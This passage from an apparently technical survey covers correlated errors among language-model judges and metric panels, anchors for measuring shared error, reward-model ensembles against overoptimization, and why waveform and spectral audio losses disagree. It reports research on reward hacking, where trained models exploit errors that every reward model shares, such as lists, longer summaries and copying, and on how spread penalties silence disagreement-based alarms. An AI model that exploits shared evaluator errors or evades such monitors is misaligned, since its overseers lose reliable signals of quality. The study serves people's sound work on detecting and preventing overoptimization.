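The variance of the mean error also limits the damage that selection can do. Suppose a developer draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab assume that the tails of the averaged error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overstatement is then at most

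√(2v log K).

The proof uses the fact that the exponential of the largest of K errors is at most the sum of their exponentials. This limits the expected largest error to (log K)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ, and minimizing this bound over λ gives the formula. The winner scored at least as high as the best candidate in the search, so its loss of quality relative to that candidate cannot exceed the difference between their errors. The expected loss is therefore at most twice the minimized bound.

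For five metrics with ρ = 0.5, v is 0.6. The bound on the overstatement is 2.35 for 100 candidates and 3.32 for 10,000, while the actual averages are 1.19 and 1.83. The bound is loose because it allows for the largest error among all the candidates, while the winner usually combines a fairly large error with high quality. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search size, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

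Adding metrics can lower v only as far as the shared variance, here 0.5, so the overstatement still grows slowly as the search grows, however large the panel is. The bound also covers searches that react to earlier scores, as long as the error still averages zero and keeps its light tails after each reaction. Training a model against the panel may break that condition by moving the model towards outputs that the judges consistently overrate.

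Afrin and Shihab tested real judges on 320 GSM8K mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. The final comparison used 120 problems held out from fitting and calibration. They measured an answer's true quality by whether it was correct.

With all five judges and 32 candidates, selecting by the plain average gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, while a perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. A single judge, chosen on separate data, gave 7.5%. Three more elaborate rules, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, each gave 10.8%, and *CARE* gave 9.2%. None of these methods had a statistically reliable difference from the plain average.

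Compared with a single judge, averaged over the choice of judge, the five-judge panel raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement by 0.107, in units where a correct answer counts as 1. These results come from a weak model that solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so they are weak evidence about stronger models.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

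The formula for the variance of the mean error has a convenient restatement. A panel of J judges has the same error variance as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

fully independent judges. This is the effective number of votes. Five judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.7, and no number of additional judges could bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine language-model judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they amounted to 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could raise that to only about 2.6. Their majority verdict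 was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, the judges all gave the same wrong label, so there was no disagreement. On the other 22, they chose different wrong labels. Some of these errors are debatable, because 36 of the 51 items came from the third of items on which the human annotators were most divided.

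Disagreement still helped identify ordinary errors. The majority verdict was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed and on 9% of those where they were unanimous. Checking every disputed item would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but it would have meant reviewing 68% of all items. The remaining 29 mistakes matter more under optimization, because a search for the highest average score favours outputs that every judge overrates, and a review of disputed items would miss them.

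The effective number of votes does not determine how often all the judges fail together. Three judges who are each wrong half the time, with errors uncorrelated in every pair, could all be wrong together on none of the items, an eighth of them or a quarter, depending on how the third judge's errors relate to the combined errors of the other two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and finds the effect in a pool of 67 language models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted between 2.1% and 2.6%. With only 17 such failures, the size of the excess is uncertain.

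The evidence that choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors is weak. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers, and a panel with one judge from each developer had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Panels of ten human annotators had an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task.

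Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may bring so little benefit. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term would remain even if the errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Improving the accuracy of individual judges reduced shared mistakes more than mixing families did.

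Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On graded criteria such as essay quality, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Part of that gap may come from noise in the labels, or from rating conventions that the human raters followed but the judges weren't given.

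### Measuring shared error with an imperfect anchor

A developer cannot detect shared error from the panel's scores alone, so they need an anchor, which is evidence about quality from outside the panel. Most anchors are noisy too. If an anchor's value is q + η, where q is quality and η is noise, subtracting it from the judges' scores adds −η to every judge's apparent error. The anchor's noise then looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, and the disagreement between them does not change.

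Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two anchors with unrelated errors, η₁ and η₂. The panel's apparent mean error is ē − η₁ when measured against one anchor and ē − η₂ against the other. Their covariance is Var(ē), because the terms containing anchor noise average to zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with a single anchor of noise variance 1 and 0.623 with two such anchors.

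The correction fails if the anchors' errors are correlated with each other or with the judges' errors. If an anchor makes the same shared error c as the panel, subtracting the anchor removes c from the apparent errors, and the panel looks better than it is. Independent noise in a single anchor is less dangerous because it makes the shared error look larger, which prompts caution.

Afrin and Shihab turned these measurements into a guarantee by deriving a certificate that bounds the error of the selected output with a chosen probability. It compares pairs of answers to the same problem, which removes any offset for that problem, and uses two anchors to estimate the variance. On the GSM8K data, one anchor was the exact answer and the other was a separate reward model.

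The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, search size and selection rule. The median variance estimate was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so every bound was as large as the scoring scale permitted. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

The average overstatement on outputs the optimizer has already selected is much easier to measure. A single noisy anchor is enough if its errors average zero and are unrelated to the panel's, because its noise cancels in the average. In the five-metric case with ρ = 0.5, a developer could run 100 separate best-of-100 searches and score each winner once with an anchor whose noise variance is 1. This would measure the overstatement of 1.19 with a standard error of about 0.12. The anchor has to score the optimized outputs,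 since shared errors that were rare before optimization may be common among the winners.

### What can serve as an anchor

The best candidates get their evidence differently from the judges. For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Such checks are useful only if some outputs pass and others fail. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the model that Afrin and Shihab tested passed none of the test suites, so the check could not distinguish better programs from worse ones. Rule-based checks can also be wrong, as the re-examined desktop-agent attempts showed.

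Trusted reference material can reduce the errors that judges share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small language models to accept or reject factual claims, some of which contained an altered number or name. Working from memory, the models unanimously accepted claims with false numbers 3.1 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent, and claims with false names 18 times as often. When given a trusted reference for each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false one. This was a best case, because the references were known to be relevant and correct. With references from an automatic search, the models still accepted fewer false claims than without references, but they also rejected more true ones.

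Human judgement is the most direct check on qualities such as helpfulness or the naturalness of speech, which no program can verify. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnostic tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, suggests using a partial gold standard instead of modelling the dependence between tests, which is hard to do reliably with ten or fewer tests. For metrics, this would mean having people rate a random sample of the optimized outputs.

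Human comparisons between two responses show which one is better but not whether either is good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the level or scale of rewards in a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Under the paper's assumption of normal noise, labels for whether each response clears two different quality thresholds are enough to determine both.

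Checking for logical consistency can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues present judges with pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. It misses every case in which both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Judges trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so their minimum can be close to zero whatever their real rate of shared error.

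Although another learned judge is the easiest anchor to obtain, it is also the hardest to trust. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral, as anchors for the same answers. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Checking against known answers to the mathematics problems showed that both models had some value, since they ranked a correct answer first on 73% and 66% of the problems where one was available. The open-ended prompts had no such check, so the negative correlation showed that the two anchors could not both be reliable, but not which was wrong.

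## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Once a developer has trained one reward model, training a few more on the same preference data costs much less than collecting new human ratings. Researchers have therefore often studied disagreement in ensembles of reward models, and their experiments bear on two separate claims. The first is that penalizing disagreement during optimization improves the outputs. The second is that disagreement predicts overoptimization, so a developer could monitor it to know when to stop. The first can be true even if the second is false, because a penalty can improve the outputs just by removing some bad ones.

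### Building an ensemble

The members of an ensemble have to differ, or they would all give the same scores. Developers usually start with several copies of one pretrained language model, replace each copy's output layer with a randomly initialized layer that produces a single number, and train every copy on the same preference data in a different order. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data through a form of bootstrapping, training each member on a random half of the comparisons at double weight.

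With both methods, every member starts from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which takes far more compute. The design that takes the least compute is in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, where Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached several output layers, or heads, to one shared network, so the members differ only in their heads.

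Reward models trained on comparisons need an adjustment before their scores can be combined. Such a model predicts that people will prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change this prediction, so two members can fit the data equally well with different offsets. The minimum could then keep coming from whichever member happened to have the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards an average of zero. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, practitioners often overlook this step and get misleadingly large spreads.

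### Putting spread into the score

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_k that k members give to one output:

- mean optimization: the average of the scores
- worst-case optimization: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted optimization: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

The coefficient λ sets how much average score the optimizer must gain to make up for each unit of variance. A developer can instead leave variance out of the objective and use it only as a warning sign.

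The following invented scores show what the two conservative rules can and can't do, with λ = 0.5:

| Output | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exploit that fools one member | 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Exploit that fools every member | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The plain mean ranks the exploit that works on one ensemble member above the sound answer, while both conservative rules rank the sound answer higher. The exploit that works on every member ranks first under all three rules.

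### How well spread tracked error before optimization

Gleave and Irving tested only the predictive value of spread. They used human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and a main reward model with 417 million parameters.

The first experiment tested active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. If variance across the ensemble indicates where it lacks information, labelling the comparisons with the highest variance should improve it the most. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one with the highest variance, until it had 4,096 labels. Across five training seeds, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

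That failure had several possible causes. For example, if the comparisons were all about equally informative, no selection rule would have helped. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a single model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from those predictions and trained ensembles on part of the data, which let them measure each ensemble's exact error on each comparison.

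The rank correlation between spread and error rose from 0.25 for ensembles of three members to a maximum of 0.36 for ensembles of 42, so spread accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Afrin and Shihab cite the experiment as a precedent for their own negative result on selection by disagreement.

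None of these summaries came from a system optimized against the ensemble. A signal that is weak on ordinary text could still become strong once training pushes a model towards unusual text. The result therefore does not show whether spread predicts overoptimization.

### Conservative objectives with clean and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues tested whether penalizing spread improves the result. They reused the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a language model of 1.4 billion being optimized. In half of the comparison, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

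The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. All three ways of combining the scores brought gains, so averaging, rather than a penalty on spread, accounted for much of the benefit. The penalty did matter with noisy labels, since the gold score eventually fell under mean optimization but not under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules. Noisy labels probably give each reward model more errors that the others don't share, the kind these rules can detect.

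Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues ran a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for 3,000 steps. The conservative objectives alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to these objectives prevented it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the language model ended with a much lower gold score.

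Ahmed and colleagues then found that the ensemble members need not be separate models. They trained against the lowest of three scores, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Three heads on one network led to about the same gold scores as three full reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with standard PPO. Gleave and Irving's explanation implies that heads on a shared network should estimate uncertainty poorly, so taking the minimum may help even when the spread of scores is a weak guide to error. However, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that spread could also be more informative on their varied instructions than on summaries.

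### What the objective does to the signal

A spread penalty changes which errors are worth exploiting. Suppose that one member of five overrates an output by x points, while the other four score it correctly. The mean rises by x/5 and the variance is 4x²/25, so with λ = 0.5 the objective changes by

0.2x − 0.08x².

The objective rises most when a single member overrates the output by 1.25 points, and an error above 2.5 points leaves it lower than no error would. If all five members overrate the output by x points, the objective rises by the full x. Training against this objective therefore discourages large errors confined to one member but still rewards errors that all members share. Low spread at the end of training is partly a result of the penalty, so it is weak evidence that the remaining high scores are deserved.

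Coste and colleagues measured this effect during PPO with 44-million-parameter reward models. With clean labels, the variance among members almost tripled under mean optimization but rose only slightly when the objective penalized it. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then rose about 2.5-fold under mean optimization and about 20% with the penalty.

An alarm set to go off when the variance doubled would have worked in both runs with mean optimization but would not have gone off in either run with the penalty. The lack of an alarm would not have ruled out overoptimization, because the penalized objective had failed to eliminate it when used without a KL penalty. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have a different problem, because a variance that was unusually high for the clean-label ensemble could be normal for the noisy-label one before any training.

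The rise in disagreement under mean optimization suggests that training had moved the model towards outputs on which the ensemble's members were less reliable. But the figures only give the change over a whole run, and measuring a lead time would require comparing when disagreement rose with when the gold score peaked.

A developer who wants to penalize spread and also monitor it could keep a few reward models out of the objective. The objective would then not directly reward agreement among those models, although optimization could still exploit the errors they share with the others.

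### Reward models that agree until something optimizes them

Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to testing such held-out reward models. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models with five different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing faithful summaries of news articles.

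The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary held-out preference data. The largest summarization models, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across models.

Best-of-n selection then revealed differences between the reward models that did not show up in this accuracy. Each model scored its own top choices higher than the other models did. Models with the same pretraining seed as the selector also rated those choices fairly high, while models with a different pretraining seed rated them significantly lower. Using larger reward models did not close this gap. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. The held-out gap therefore depended on which model was held out, and a held-out model that shared its pretraining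 with the optimized metric understated the problem.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training progressed, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the two models had different pretraining seeds.

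This is good evidence that disagreement rises with optimization pressure, but weaker evidence that disagreement predicts a loss of quality. Some of the fall in correlation may be due to range restriction, because a trained model's five summaries may be closer to one another in quality than the original model's. The experiment also didn't test whether the correlation crossed some threshold before quality began to fall.

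### What more diverse ensembles achieved

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds gave the best results overall. The main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. In the summarization task, it scored the best-of-n output higher than an ordinary output 90% of the time when the selector was the mean of such an ensemble, 87.3% when the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for the average single model.

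The method of combining scores mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble's members. The plain mean was usually the best method or close to it. Taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, though with smaller summarization models, both it and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better than the mean. These results support penalizing spread less strongly than those of Coste and colleagues, perhaps because the preferences came from people rather than from a gold model with added noise.

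Reinforcement learning moved the language models much further than best-of-n did, and the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still rising. The fall was most pronounced with single reward models, and it was also common with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. When the members had different pretraining seeds, it occurred only with the smallest reward models.

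Because this evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared outputs using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. These comparisons also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse, so the original evaluator had evidently failed to detect some of the damage.

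### Exploits that every member rewarded

Members of the ensemble still agreed under some kinds of overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways reinforcement learning changed outputs, and compared models trained against the ensemble's mean with models trained against its individual members.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, with little difference between preferred and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble, or against any of three of its five members, the share was roughly 50%. In the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization greatly amplified both tendencies. Training for faithfulness instead made news summaries shorter and left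 them with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific statements has fewer chances to contradict its source.

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from their training data. Optimization pushes outputs away from that boundary into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

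*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, the policy trained on their mean converges to the best policy for the reward they would give on average. That average reward includes any bias the models share.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty with less compute. Two were ensembles, one with small networks on top of a fixed language model and one with lightweight adapters throughout it. The third method randomly switched off parts of the network on repeated passes, and the fourth calculated uncertainty statistically for a single linear output layer.

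Each method produced an interval around every score. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses didn't overlap, and the main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident wrong ones. No method was best across all datasets and model sizes. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method, and the two methods that left the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model. *RewardUQ* deliberately covers only accuracy and calibration on fixed preference data, so its ranking of methods might not hold for outputs optimized against them.

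Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, studied a different kind of penalty. The usual KL penalty subtracts a term proportional to log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each output y. They multiply this term by the variance σ²(y) of the reward estimate, so the objective for each output is

R(y) − σ²(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

A model can still produce an output on which the reward models disagree, but it incurs a larger penalty for making that output more common. In an example with three options, a policy that ignored variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that accounted for variance.

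For a larger test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the standard method and 80 times with the new one, which penalizes movement towards uncertain outputs. Ten identically configured reward models supplied the mean and variance, and a separate, larger reward model evaluated the results. The share of runs that ended below the original model's reward was 29% with the standard method and 5% with the new one. The average reward was 0.31 and 0.34, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

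In six further experiments, language models gave each text a range of scores, and the new method lowered the share of bad runs by 5 to 29 percentage points. But Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range and drew the training reward at random from within it. This made the errors independent noise, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when the evaluators share a mistake.

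*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement to find errors in reward models. Its method, Adv-RM, searches for high-scoring responses on which an ensemble disagrees, then adds them to the reward model's training data. It found low-quality responses that leading reward models rated highly, and training on them made later reinforcement learning more stable. The method takes about three times as much compute as standard training from human feedback, and it can miss responses that every reward model overrates. These results show that searching for disagreement can uncover some exploitable errors, but not that average disagreement would warn of a decline during an ordinary training run.

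### Judge spread in rubric-based training

In rubric-based training, the ensemble can consist of LLM judges. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using pairs of judges. The training algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When the two judges' ratings of a response differed by more than a threshold, the researchers replaced its reward with the average of the other responses in its group, so the response had no effect on the update.

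They measured medical performance on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge gave a score of 0.296, and training with only DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.338. Averaging the two judges gave 0.307, and ignoring responses they disagreed on raised this to 0.347. Another pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, scored 0.330 when the researchers gave more weight to the more confident judge, and 0.364 when they also filtered out disagreements. The best single judge had reached 0.339.

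The filter was sensitive to its threshold. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the first pair scored 0.314 without a filter. It scored 0.273 when the filter removed 2% of responses, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would hurt when removing 5% helps, so variation between training runs may explain part of the pattern. On science questions, the best threshold removed about 24% of responses, and the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

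These results support using spread to filter the training signal, but the filter can't correct a preference the judges share. In runs with a single judge, the share of medical answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to between 16% and 97%, depending on the judge. Two judges that both reward length would agree on a needlessly long answer, so the filter would keep it. The filter could also discard a response when only one judge correctly flags a safety problem.

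### When the world changes and the ensemble agrees

A study of robot control tests more directly whether spread predicts error, because a simulator supplies the true outcome. A world model predicts what will happen after a robot acts, and planners often use disagreement between several such models as a sign that a prediction is unreliable. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested three predictors on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. All three received images through the same fixed visual encoder.

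Under familiar conditions, disagreement was informative about error over short periods. One step ahead, its rank correlation with the error in the block's predicted position was 0.56, higher than Gleave and Irving had found for reward models. When the predictors used their own earlier predictions as input, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Both error and disagreement grew with the number of steps, so over a whole sequence the step number alone ranked errors as well as disagreement did.

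The same problem can affect tests of reward-model ensembles. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) correlates an ensemble's spread during training with the gap that measures reward hacking. If both usually increase during training, they will be correlated even if spread adds no information beyond how long training has run. A better test would compare spread across runs at the same step.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 sequences and compared each with an identical sequence that had no change. They also recorded how far each one-step prediction was from the next observation. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged sequence:

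| Change | Error in block position | Ensemble disagreement | Difference from next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Friction increases | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove, at the first affected step | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The predictors' inputs gave no warning of the shove, but two steps later, when those inputs showed that the block had moved, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level. An alarm tuned to go off in 5% of unchanged sequences went off in only 2% of sequences with a slippery floor. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

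None of these sequences came from a process that searched for errors to exploit. The closest test to optimization had the robot take actions unlike those in the training data. By the tenth step, error had risen to 2.6 times its normal level and disagreement to 1.2 times.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak removed all signs of movement from the recent images given to the predictors. Prediction error changed by no more than a few percent, even on the slippery floor, where the predictors needed to use the block's sliding. The floor had behaved the same way throughout training, so the predictors had learned not to use the block's response to a push. More varied random seeds would therefore be unlikely to help, because every member of the ensemble would still not use the evidence that the floor had changed.

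The study used one task and three predictors, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. Better-trained predictors would probably have different false-alarm rates. But the published model ignored motion in the same way, so short training doesn't explain that failure. The difference from the next observation responded to all three physical changes in the table, but a robot can calculate it only after it has acted.

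## Why time-domain and spectral error can disagree without any gaming

Fidelity metrics for sound, images and weather maps often measure different things by definition, unlike the reward models in an ensemble. A disagreement between them can be harmless, or it can show which metric a developer optimized.

### What each measure ignores

Let x be a reference recording with L samples and x̂ a system's output. The mean squared error on the waveform compares them sample by sample:

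MSE = (1/L) Σ (x̂[n] − x[n])²

Time-domain error counts every difference, including those nobody can hear. It can also improve without any audible benefit, as *SDR* (Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues, 2018) shows for the closely related signal-to-noise ratio. If speech and noise have equal energy, the ratio is 0 dB. Halving the recording's amplitude raises the ratio to 3 dB, although the speech is just as noisy as before.

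Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR), which rescales the reference to fit the output before measuring the error:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖αx‖² / ‖αx − x̂‖²), with α = x̂ᵀx / ‖x‖²

If r is the correlation between the two waveforms, this simplifies to 10 log₁₀(r² / (1 − r²)). SI-SDR therefore does not depend on volume. Because r is squared, flipping the waveform's polarity does not change the score either. SI-SDR is still very sensitive to timing.

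Spectral losses start from the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a sound into short overlapping frames and describes each one as a sum of waves. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position within the cycle. The losses compare only the magnitudes. With S for the reference magnitudes and Ŝ for the output's, Hayes, Shier and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis*, give three common forms:

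- spectral convergence: √Σ(S − Ŝ)² / √ΣS²
- log magnitude: Σ|log S − log Ŝ|
- linear magnitude: Σ|S − Ŝ|

A multi-resolution loss is a weighted sum of such terms over several frame lengths, because long frames separate nearby pitches but smear short events, and short frames do the reverse. Published versions use four to twelve settings. Changing the volume changes the loss, but inverting the polarity does not, and a short delay barely does. Phase, by contrast, is highly sensitive to time shifts, and *A Survey of Deep Learning for Complex Speech Spectrograms* (Xie and Tan, 2025) lists this among the reasons phase is hard to model.

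The two errors can disagree because the spectral error discards phase, not because it is computed in the frequency domain. By Parseval's theorem, which Chandran, Roque dos Santos and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Spectral Regularization for Diffusion Models*, the total squared error is the same over samples as over Fourier coefficients that keep their phase, so a spectral squared error that kept phase could never disagree with the waveform error.

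### A delayed tone

A 1 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz repeats every 16 samples, so each sample of delay shifts its phase by 22.5°. For a phase shift θ, the correlation with the original is cos θ and SI-SDR is 20 log₁₀|cot θ|. The table gives the scores for a tone with an average power of 1:

| Delay | Phase shift | Waveform MSE | SI-SDR | Change in magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample (0.06 ms) | 22.5° | 0.15 | 7.7 dB | none |
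| 2 samples (0.125 ms) | 45° | 0.59 | 0 dB | none |
| 4 samples (0.25 ms) | 90° | 2.00 | −∞ | none |
| 8 samples (0.5 ms) | 180° | 4.00 | +∞ | none |

The delay leaves the spectral magnitudes exactly unchanged if the tone is steady and each frame holds a whole number of cycles. With a delay of four samples, SI-SDR is as low as for an output unrelated to the reference. With a delay of eight samples, the tone is an upside-down copy of the reference, so SI-SDR is perfect but the squared error is at its maximum. Silence would have a squared error of 1, half that of the tone delayed by four samples.

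Speech mixes many frequencies, so r is the average of the cosines of their phase shifts, weighted by energy. A delay of 0.25 ms shifts a 100 Hz component by only 9°, so r falls less for speech with most of its energy at low frequencies than for the tone.

### The same effect in trained speech enhancers

Kolbæk, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement*, found the effect in neural networks that remove noise from speech. They trained one network design with six losses. Two compare waveforms, and the other four work mainly from short-time magnitudes. Those four include STOI, which estimates intelligibility from how loudness varies in each frequency band; an extended version of STOI; and an approximation to PESQ, a standard predictor of listeners' quality ratings.

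The table shows results for speech mixed with noise of equal strength. SDR is an older ratio that first applies a short filter to the reference, chosen to match the output as closely as possible, so it can compensate for a small delay.

| Training loss | SI-SDR (dB) | SDR (dB) | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (noisy input) | −1.05 | −0.92 | 0.75 |
| Waveform squared error | 9.46 | 10.09 | 0.90 |
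| SI-SDR | 9.96 | 10.55 | 0.91 |
| Magnitude squared error | −2.66 | 8.75 | 0.90 |
| STOI | −2.16 | 7.54 | 0.92 |
| Extended STOI | −12.73 | 6.73 | 0.92 |
| PESQ approximation | −17.95 | 4.69 | 0.88 |

The networks trained with the four magnitude-based losses all lowered the recordings' SI-SDR, but they scored about as well on STOI as the networks trained with the other two losses. Kolbæk and colleagues found that some of the output waveforms were inverted and some were shifted by a few samples. Inverting a waveform doesn't change its SI-SDR, so they attribute the low scores to the shifts. These were shorter than 1 ms, whereas a delay in a hearing aid or phone usually becomes noticeable only at 10 to 30 ms.

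Two other patterns in their results fit this explanation. With the magnitude loss, SI-SDR levelled off as the input became cleaner, reaching −1.86 dB when the speech was 10 dB louder than the noise and only −1.68 dB when it was 20 dB louder. A fixed delay would set such a ceiling, unlike leftover noise. In a separate comparison of four learning rates, the same loss gave SI-SDR values of 6.59, −4.32, 8.10 and −3.51 dB, while STOI stayed at 0.91 or 0.92. A magnitude loss does not determine the exact delay, so each training run can settle on a different one.

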